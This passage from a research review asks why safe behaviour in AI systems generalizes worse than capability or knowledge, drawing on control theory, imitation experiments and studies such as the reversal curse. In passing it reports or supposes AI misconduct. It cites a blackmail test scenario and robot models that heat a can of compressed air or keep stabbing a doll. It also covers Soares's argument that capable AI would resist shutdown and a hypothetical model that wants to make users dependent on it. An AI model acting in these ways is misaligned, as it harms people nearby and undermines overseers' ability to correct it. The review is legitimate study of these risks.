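Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for linear control, a standard model of steering a machine. The machine's state x is a list of numbers, such as its position and speed, and changes at each step according to

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t,

where u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance, such as wind. The task is a matrix Q that sets how much each kind of deviation from zero costs. The agent loses xᵀQx + uᵀRu at every step, where R sets the cost of acting.

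For each task there is an ordinary controller K_ord(Q), a matrix that turns the current state into the best action when disturbances are random and average out to zero. There is also a safe controller K_safe(Q), which gets the best result under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Under three technical conditions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] · Lip(K_ord).

‖A‖ measures how much of the state can carry over to the next step, ‖B‖ how strongly actions affect the state, and ‖R⁻¹‖ how small the penalty on actions is. The number α is between 0 and 1 and is largest when all three reach their extremes in the same direction.

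The factor in front of Lip(K_ord) can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe controller changes more sharply. With the values used in one set of simulations (‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1, α = 0.9), the factor is about 4.9 if ‖A‖ is 0.05 and 0.8 if ‖A‖ is 0.3. The estimated Lipschitz constant was still consistently higher for the safe controller, even in random systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

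The guarantee is strongest for machines that nearly settle without control. The proof's upper limit on the ordinary controller's constant shrinks in proportion to ‖A‖, so the ratio becomes large partly because the ordinary controller hardly needs to adapt to the task. A Lipschitz constant also measures only the sharpest change, so a safe controller could change sharply for a few tasks and still be easy to learn for all the others.

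### Quadcopters and customer records

In a second setting, a small neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another was trained to withstand the worst push of up to 20% of the quadcopter's weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and were tested on 10 others.

In the third setting, a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, learned to create and update records in customer-management software by copying GPT-5.2. The safe version of GPT-5.2 had instructions to warn the user in certain cases, such as before saving personal information or entering a phone number with too few digits. Llama was not given these instructions and had to learn to give the warnings from examples. It trained on 24 types of task and was tested on 6 others.

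The table shows the students' errors. For linear control and the quadcopter, this is the squared error divided by the squared size of the teacher's action. For customer records, it is the share of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | New examples of familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Unsafe | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Linear control | Safe | 0.02% | 40% |
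| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands pushes | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

In all three settings, the safe and unsafe students did about equally well on familiar tasks, but the safe students did clearly worse on new ones. This is good evidence that success on familiar tasks, even on new examples of them, poorly predicts whether safe behavior will carry over to new tasks.

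The comparison is weaker evidence that safety itself is the reason. The quadcopter student received its own state and the target's position, but not the positions of the cubes. It had to work out where the cubes were from flights that avoided them, and a new target could lie behind a cube that no training flight had come near. That would be an ordinary gap in the training data. Such a gap can't explain the result with pushes, where no obstacles were hidden. In that experiment, though, the researchers trained the safe teacher for up to 1,000 rounds and the unsafe one for 200, and the longer training against an adversary may have made the safe teacher more irregular.

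The measure for customer records has a different problem. Warnings to the user are free text, so a sensible warning counts as an error if its wording differs slightly from the teacher's. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the unsafe one 2,349, and the extra 14% must have been mostly warnings. On a familiar type of task the student could have learned the teacher's usual phrasing, but on a new type it would have had to compose its own. Differences in wording could account for much of the rise from 16.5% to 25.9%.

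### From linear control to language models

The theorem covers only safety in the sense of withstanding disturbances, and only learning by imitation. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and also that their proof concerns Lipschitz constants and relies on earlier work to connect these to generalization. Their only language model experiment used a very small model and found by far the smallest relative difference between safe and unsafe students.

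Refusing also differs from steering because the same sentence can decline almost any harmful request. A model that refused everything would be copying a constant function, whose Lipschitz constant is zero. The difficulty comes from having to help with harmless requests as well. A question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person differ by a word or two but need opposite replies. The argument applies better to an agent that must finish a task safely, such as tidying a customer database without exposing anyone's address, because what counts as safe depends on the details of the task.

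How sharply an action changes also depends on how the agent represents the task. If the drone's input included which side of the pillar the target was on, the safe rule would be trivial. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution. A large pretrained model may already have some such representations, since it can represent many different requests as harmful. The small networks in the control experiments started with no such knowledge.

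### Why capabilities might generalize further than alignment

Soares made a more general argument in 2022 that doesn't depend on how complicated safe behavior is. He argued that accurate beliefs and good planning help with almost any goal, so many different kinds of training push a system toward the same way of thinking. He calls the goal that this thinking serves a "free parameter" and argues that nothing comparable pushes it toward what the developers want.

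Soares expects this to matter most when a system becomes able to master fields far outside its training, a transition he calls the "sharp left turn". Its abilities would carry over to those fields, but training it to accept shutdown, for example, would fail because a capable planner has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who reproduced, but it gave them a desire for food and sex rather than a desire to spread their genes. People eventually became clever enough to understand evolution and to invent condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

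Critics dispute the analogy. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that humans gained abilities suddenly for reasons specific to evolution. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that natural selection could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. AI systems, by contrast, will probably have concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in their development, so these concepts are more likely to shape their motives.

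In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026), the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq makes a version of the argument that doesn't need the analogy. One of its two main premises is that almost any training task rewards ability, while few reward good values. If developers meant to train a model on weather data but gave it the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would still learn something useful. Training in values has to be much more precise. If human raters reward agreeable answers more than sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable. Bushnaq concludes that training can select for the wrong values even in situations it covers, so the problem is not only one of generalization.

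The other premise is that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values. Suppose a flaw in the training data teaches a model that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with a 2. When the model uses a wrong answer to design a bridge, its calculations will be inconsistent, and it can trace the mistake. Now suppose flawed training makes a model kind but also gives it a desire to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but the desire won't make any calculation fail. Whether the model tries to change depends on what it already values. Bushnaq grants that it could want to have the values its developers intended, but they would first have to train that wish into it reliably.

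Both premises seem broadly right, but evidence from current models suggests exceptions. Ordinary training sometimes rewards good behavior. In OpenAI's document experiment, nearly all the chat scores improved during reinforcement learning that didn't target safety. Training on beneficial traits in health conversations also improved behavior in other areas, so the target for good values may be wider than Bushnaq suggests, at least when developers aim for it.

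Experience also corrects a model's false beliefs only when they make it fail at its task. A model that controls a robot and puts a can of compressed air on a burner as instructed has completed its task, and it gets no feedback that it overlooked the risk of an explosion. Mistakes about harm to other people often go uncorrected in this way. A model could therefore stay ignorant of such harm for the same reason it could keep a bad value, since neither makes it fail at its task.

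### The case for alignment generalizing further

Other researchers argue the reverse, that alignment should generalize further than capabilities because judging an outcome is easier than achieving it. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and most people can tell whether a meal is good without being able to cook it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part that scores replies is often a simple layer on top of a language model, yet it works fairly well. People also discuss their values often, so a model can learn about those values from ordinary text. It can judge whether many situations are ethical about as well as people can.

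On this view, uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging outcomes than when acting. A model that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it's bad and usually do no harm. An agent trying to achieve something difficult has no such simple rule, because it has to take some risks to make progress.

Some of these points are weaker evidence than they seem. Assuming the worst leads to refusals of harmless requests, which is itself a problem. Proponents also note that young children know what they want long before they can get it. This supports the claim that an agent can judge outcomes by its own values, but children's wants sometimes differ from their parents'. Developers need an agent to judge outcomes by the developers' values and then act on those judgments.

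### Recognizing value and acting on it

The two sides contradict each other less than their slogans suggest. One is mostly about whether a model can recognize what people value, and the other about whether it acts on this. Let J be the share of harmful requests that a model recognizes as harmful, and let M be the share of those recognized that it then declines. If it never declines a request without recognizing the harm, the share it declines overall is

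B = J · M.

Suppose that in chat J is 98% and M is 99%, and that in a new setting J falls to 95% and M to 60% (all invented numbers). Then B falls from 97% to 57%, almost entirely because M fell. Someone who measured only J would correctly report that the model's grasp of values generalizes very well, even though its alignment, as measured by B, does not.

Soares expected models to answer moral questions as well as any other kind, and wrote in advance that he would not find this reassuring. At least one proponent of the opposing view admits to not fully understanding how training instills values in an agent. The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* describes the disagreement in similar terms. Optimists argue that a model robustly motivated to be helpful or harmless will be guided by that motivation in a wide variety of situations, while pessimists question whether the model has such a motivation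 at all.

People still disagree about whether good judgment can be turned into good behavior. If J stays high in new settings, developers can have a model judge its own actions there and train on the results, which would supply examples for situations that people never thought to write about. Optimists expect this to raise M almost everywhere, while pessimists expect the model to learn whatever the judge approves, including actions it wrongly approves. Even some optimists admit that training an agent against a much weaker judge can expose the judge's mistakes.

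### What evidence would separate the explanations?

The five explanations based on training methods each imply that a particular change to current training should close much of the gap. If Slutzky and colleagues are right, some gap should remain between safe and unsafe behavior even when both are trained with the same amount, variety and timing. If Soares and Bushnaq are right, values should drift or fail as models become more capable, unless developers give precise feedback on those values.

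In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed training methods and data for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the improvement extended to a held-out benchmark. This suggests that existing methods could be improved a lot. But safe behavior could still be inherently harder to generalize than unsafe behavior, even if better methods make it fail less often.

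A more direct test would add a third teacher to Slutzky and colleagues' experiments, one that follows rules as complicated as the safe teacher's but unrelated to safety. In the customer-record setting, it might send the user a note before saving any record whose name begins with M. If students copied this teacher as badly on new tasks as they copy the safe one, the difficulty would come from having to learn extra conditions, and safety would be hard only because it usually involves them. Another useful test would give one group of students the safety rules or the positions of the cubes. If their errors on new tasks fell to the level of the unsafe teacher's students, missing information would be the more likely cause.

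Researchers could also keep the total number of demonstrations fixed and spread them over more types of task. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training models on more types of decision in more contexts. The coverage explanation predicts that this would help a lot. Under Slutzky and colleagues' account, it could also help, but the safe student should need many more types of task than the unsafe one to reach the same error. They conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough, so broader training could still be very effective.

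Soares's argument is harder to test because it is mainly about systems whose work people can no longer check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, and that the difficult part is knowing whether models behave well for reasons that will hold where no one can check. Soares wrote that seeing AI pass certain ability thresholds without a sharp left turn might change his mind, but he didn't specify which thresholds, so it is hard to say how much the progress since 2022 should count against his argument.

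Bushnaq's claim about self-correction is easier to test on existing models. Researchers could fine-tune a model to have both a false belief, such as the one about logarithms, and an unwanted value, such as a desire to make users dependent on it, with the same number of examples of each. They could then have it work on long projects that give feedback on results but never on values. If Bushnaq is right, the model should work around the false belief within a project, and reinforcement learning on such projects should gradually remove it, while the unwanted value persists. If both faded at the same rate, or neither faded, the difference between beliefs and values would matter less than Bushnaq assumes.

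## Testing knowledge as strictly as behavior

Safety researchers usually search for situations where a model misbehaves, while most tests of knowledge average over ordinary questions. Anthropic repeatedly revised its blackmail scenario to make blackmail seem like the only option, but few researchers keep rewriting a geography question until a model gets it wrong. Part of the apparent gap between knowledge and behavior could come from this difference in testing.

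### Average, worst and best cases

Suppose a model has a 3% chance of failing on each phrasing of an item, and its failures are independent. It passes a single phrasing 97% of the time, but the probability that it passes all of n phrasings is

(1 − 0.03)^n,

which is only about 54% for n = 20. If the item is a fact and a researcher asks about it once, the model scores 97%. If the item is a refusal and a researcher tries 20 phrasings and counts any failure, the model scores 54%. The scoring rule alone produces the difference of 43 points.

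Real failures are rarely independent, so the average failure rate doesn't determine the worst case. If the model always failed on 3% of items and never on the others, it would pass all 20 phrasings on 97% of items. Scoring can also overstate what a model knows if one correct answer in many tries counts as success. A model that recalls a fact only 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of getting it right at least once in 20 independent tries.

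Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, applied a lenient and a strict rule to the same 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in at least one of two prompts that included the original text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model answered all four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model had to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but the strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answered without thinking first. With thinking, they still missed 11% to 12%.

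So a model can seem to know almost everything under one rule and miss more than a quarter of it under another, without anyone trying to trick it. (The rules differ in more than strictness, since the encoding prompts also supplied a passage of context.)

Calderon and colleagues found that rewording the questions had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. Refusals seem more sensitive to wording, since a change of tense can weaken them considerably. But the study compared overall distributions of scores, which can match even if a model misses different facts in each phrasing. It also used natural rewordings and did not search for ones that cause failures. Knowledge can also depend on wording, as Shaib and colleagues showed by tying facts to sentence patterns.

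### Facts that work in only one direction

The best-known failure of knowledge to transfer is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. They always stated 30 of the facts with the description before the name, and another 30 with the name first. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order.

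The researchers then gave the largest model a description and asked for the name. It answered correctly 96.7% of the time for facts it had learned with the description first and 0% of the time for facts it had learned with the name first. For the name-first facts, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data.

Ordinary training gives the model little reason to learn the reverse. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains the model to predict the film from the director, p(film | director), but not the director from the film, p(director | film), which it needs to answer who directed the film. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with methods that hide part of a sentence and train the model to restore it. These methods improved reversal, but accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers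 never hid the answer to the reverse question. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it did so 79% of the time. Given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries was enough. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. The researchers suspect that the training text less often mentions the parent before the child. GPT-4's training to protect people's privacy may also have contributed, but base models from the Llama family showed the same pattern.

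Grosse and colleagues, cited by Berglund and colleagues, report that the reversal curse also affects pretraining and extends to translation between languages, so it isn't just a defect of late training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that it persists even with trillions of training tokens, because many facts appear rarely. They propose training on reversed text as well as the original. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success with a different change to the training data.

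Recent models do much better on real facts. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it could recall 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions but can't always recall it.

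This conclusion goes further than the evidence. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can check it using the forward fact, that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. Thinking might help in the same way, by letting the model generate several bands and check each one. In experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues, models with standard training still scored near 0% when their training data stated a new fact in only one direction. Newer models may do well on Wikipedia facts mainly because their training text states more of those facts in both orders.

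*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test also needs statements that remain true when reversed. Every dog is a mammal, but a model that concluded every mammal is a dog would be generalizing too far.

### One task over several turns

Skills can also fail to transfer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions for six kinds of task, such as programming and arithmetic, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight.

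Splitting the instructions reduced the scores of 15 models by 39% on average. When the models got all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the drop.

The researchers ran each task ten times and measured the average score, aptitude and unreliability. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Two models that both succeed in 60% of runs can differ widely on these measures. A model that solves every task in six of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0.

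In split conversations, aptitude fell by 16%, but unreliability rose by 112%. Looking only at each model's best runs would have shown a modest loss and missed the much larger drop in its worst runs. The scoring even favored the split conversations, because a model could attempt an answer at every turn and got credit for the best one, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper.

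The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found only a slightly smaller drop in newer models, 33% compared with 39% before. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3 14B.

Whether this counts as a failure of knowledge is debatable. Laban and colleagues found that models often guess the missing details, answer too early and then rely on their wrong answers. Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) likewise attributes the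 drop to misreading what the user wants, not to a lack of ability. If a model can solve the problem but handles the conversation badly, at least part of the failure is behavioral.

Factual questions are a better test of knowledge. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split questions that require combining several facts into clues such as "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". When ten models had to answer from memory, their average score fell 17%, from 23.0 to 19.0 out of 100. Rewording the question as a list of clues accounted for 2.5 of the 4 points, and spreading the clues over several turns accounted for the other 1.5. Rewording can therefore lower scores on knowledge questions when it makes them more indirect. Some models lose much less than others, though. When the models could also consult retrieved documents, Gemma 4 31B lost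 only 0.7 points on average.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a larger drop on real patients' medical questions, where GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. But a patient's follow-up questions may be harder than the first.

### Facts that a model learns late

If post-trained behavior generalizes narrowly because models learn it late, facts that models learn late should generalize narrowly too. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fine-tuned on new facts with a copy given the same facts in its prompt.

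On questions about the invented celebrities from the reversal curse study, the copy with the facts in its prompt answered nearly all the reverse questions correctly, and the fine-tuned copy answered almost none. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to four possible names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned copy did worse than that because it always gave higher probabilities to names that had appeared as answers in its training. The prompt did not list the four names, so the model could not check each one in the forward direction.

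Fine-tuning worked better when the facts formed a coherent system. In an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, the fine-tuned model got reversals right more often than chance, perhaps because related facts offered another route to the answer. Fine-tuning often did better than putting the facts in the prompt when the training data also included rephrasings, reversals and inferences that a language model had written from those facts. Late learning can apparently generalize well if the data are varied enough.

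But what a model learns in pretraining can also be narrow. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. A companion paper with the same title (2023) reports that models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when pretraining included one biography per person. When it included five per person, reworded and with their sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly.

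Allen-Zhu and Li trace this to where the model stores a fact. If Anya Forger's birthplace always follows her birth date in the same text, the model can learn to predict it from all the preceding words and then fail to retrieve it when a question contains only her name. When the order and wording vary, only her name reliably predicts the birthplace, so the model learns to connect the two. Translating the training text from English to French also helped, but further fine-tuning on questions could not repair badly stored knowledge.

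These biographies were part of pretraining, so the experiment shows that pretraining doesn't guarantee broad generalization, but it doesn't test knowledge that a model learns late. Well-known facts usually appear in many forms on the web, which may be why models can use them flexibly. Consistent with this, Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% from the most visited pages but only 63.3% from the least visited.

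### Content and stage

The table separates content from training stage, which the usual comparison between knowledge and behavior mixes.

| | Learned early | Learned late |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Mostly broad for popular facts (Calderon and colleagues), but nearly unusable when each fact appeared in only one text (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Almost no reversal after ordinary fine-tuning (Berglund and colleagues), much better with varied restatements (Lampinen and colleagues) |
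| **Behavior** | Documents about well-behaved AIs improve answers to questions (Tice and colleagues), with mixed results in agentic settings | Refusals weaken with tools (Rodríguez and colleagues), but some trained traits spread widely (Jagadeesh and colleagues) |

The closest match is in the top row. With one biography per person, models answered more than 85% of the test questions correctly if pretraining included questions about other people, but 9.7% if those questions came only in fine-tuning. With varied biographies, questions in fine-tuning alone were enough to reach 96.6%. In the bottom row, Tice and colleagues compared early and late documents directly and found little difference, but they tested only two-option questions.

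The columns are harder to compare because none of these studies taught the same model new facts and new rules of behavior at the same stage, using equally many and equally varied examples. The studies are good evidence that knowledge can also generalize narrowly, but not that it generalizes as narrowly as behavior does under the same training.

### When the tests match

Unequal scoring can't explain the whole gap. Sun and colleagues found that refusal dropped with robots, and Rodríguez and colleagues found that it dropped with tools. Both drops were differences between average rates, so neither depends on a search for the worst case.

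Models that warned in text that a can could explode put it on the burner when they controlled the robot, even though they had the same object list in both settings. The robot study used only one wording per task. A different wording might change the size of the drop between the settings, but a fair comparison would need to use it in both.

### Unused knowledge or unheeded values

A model that heats the can may have failed to use its knowledge that the can could explode, or it may have foreseen the explosion and ignored its values. We can't tell which happened from the transcripts, because a model may not write down what it foresees. The trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol stabbed the doll and kept going "to make the stab unambiguous" looks more like the second case, but it isn't clear which value the model ignored, since the target was a doll.

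The object list included the compressed air but not what heat would do to it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding to the prompt that the can might burst and injure someone nearby. If the model then refused as often as it did in text, it had probably failed to use what it knew. If it still heated the can, ignorance of the danger could not explain why. Any warning might make a model more cautious, so a control prompt should mention a harmless consequence, such as the can's paint changing color.

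A model can also know more than its yes-or-no answers show. In pilot work for his study of human and AI texts, Laubrock had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judge short chat messages, including ones they had written themselves. GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Opus at most 14%. But Opus's confidence ratings ranked a random AI message above a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Opus had useful information about who wrote the messages but required very strong evidence before answering "AI".

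Refusals may fail in the same way, so a fair comparison should include harmless requests. Let H and F again be the shares of harmful and harmless requests, here those that a model flags or declines. Its ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z is the same conversion as in the formula for the refusal threshold. Suppose that in a browser, a model labels 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones as harmful when someone asks. Its d′ is about 2.56. While doing the tasks, it declines 50% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones (all invented numbers), which gives a d′ of about 2.33. The model's actions distinguish harmful from harmless requests nearly as well as its judgments do, but it needs more evidence before it will refuse. Requiring too much evidence may itself be a fault in the model's values, but teaching it more about harm would do little to correct it.

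### A fair test

A fair test would teach a model new facts and new rules in the same way, then check how well it applies each in the same unfamiliar setting. The facts and rules could concern an invented company. One fact might be that a product called Velmar spoils above 8°C, and one rule might be that shipping Velmar requires a second person's approval. Researchers would teach the model several hundred of each through chat, with the same number and variety of examples for facts as for rules, and then have it operate simulated warehouse software.

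The warehouse tasks would not mention the facts or the rules. Software logs would show whether the model chose a refrigerated truck and whether it waited for approval, so neither test would contain a hint. For each item, researchers would try 20 phrasings of the task and report the average, the share of items that passed every phrasing and the share that passed at least one. They would also include products that need neither cold storage nor approval, to catch a model that just takes every precaution. If B is the score for rules and K the score for facts, the quantity of interest is

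[B(chat) − B(warehouse)] − [K(chat) − K(warehouse)].

If the gap were clearly positive under all three ways of scoring, behavior would transfer worse than knowledge even under equally strict tests. If the gap were positive only when researchers scored rules by their worst case and facts by their average, it would come from the scoring.

Rules also tend to get in the way of finishing a task, whereas facts usually help. Waiting for approval delays the shipment, and a model with a strong tendency to finish might skip the approval for that reason alone. Some of the facts should therefore also be inconvenient. For example, acting on a fact about the cargo could mean waiting until tomorrow for the only refrigerated truck. If the model ignored inconvenient facts as often as inconvenient rules, its tendency to finish would be a better explanation than anything special about values.

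Researchers could repeat the experiment with the same facts and rules in pretraining, which would fill all four cells of the table with matched evidence. The results might still not apply to real refusals. A rule about shipping Velmar is arbitrary, but a model learns a great deal about stalking in pretraining, and that could make a refusal to help a stalker generalize more easily to a new setting.
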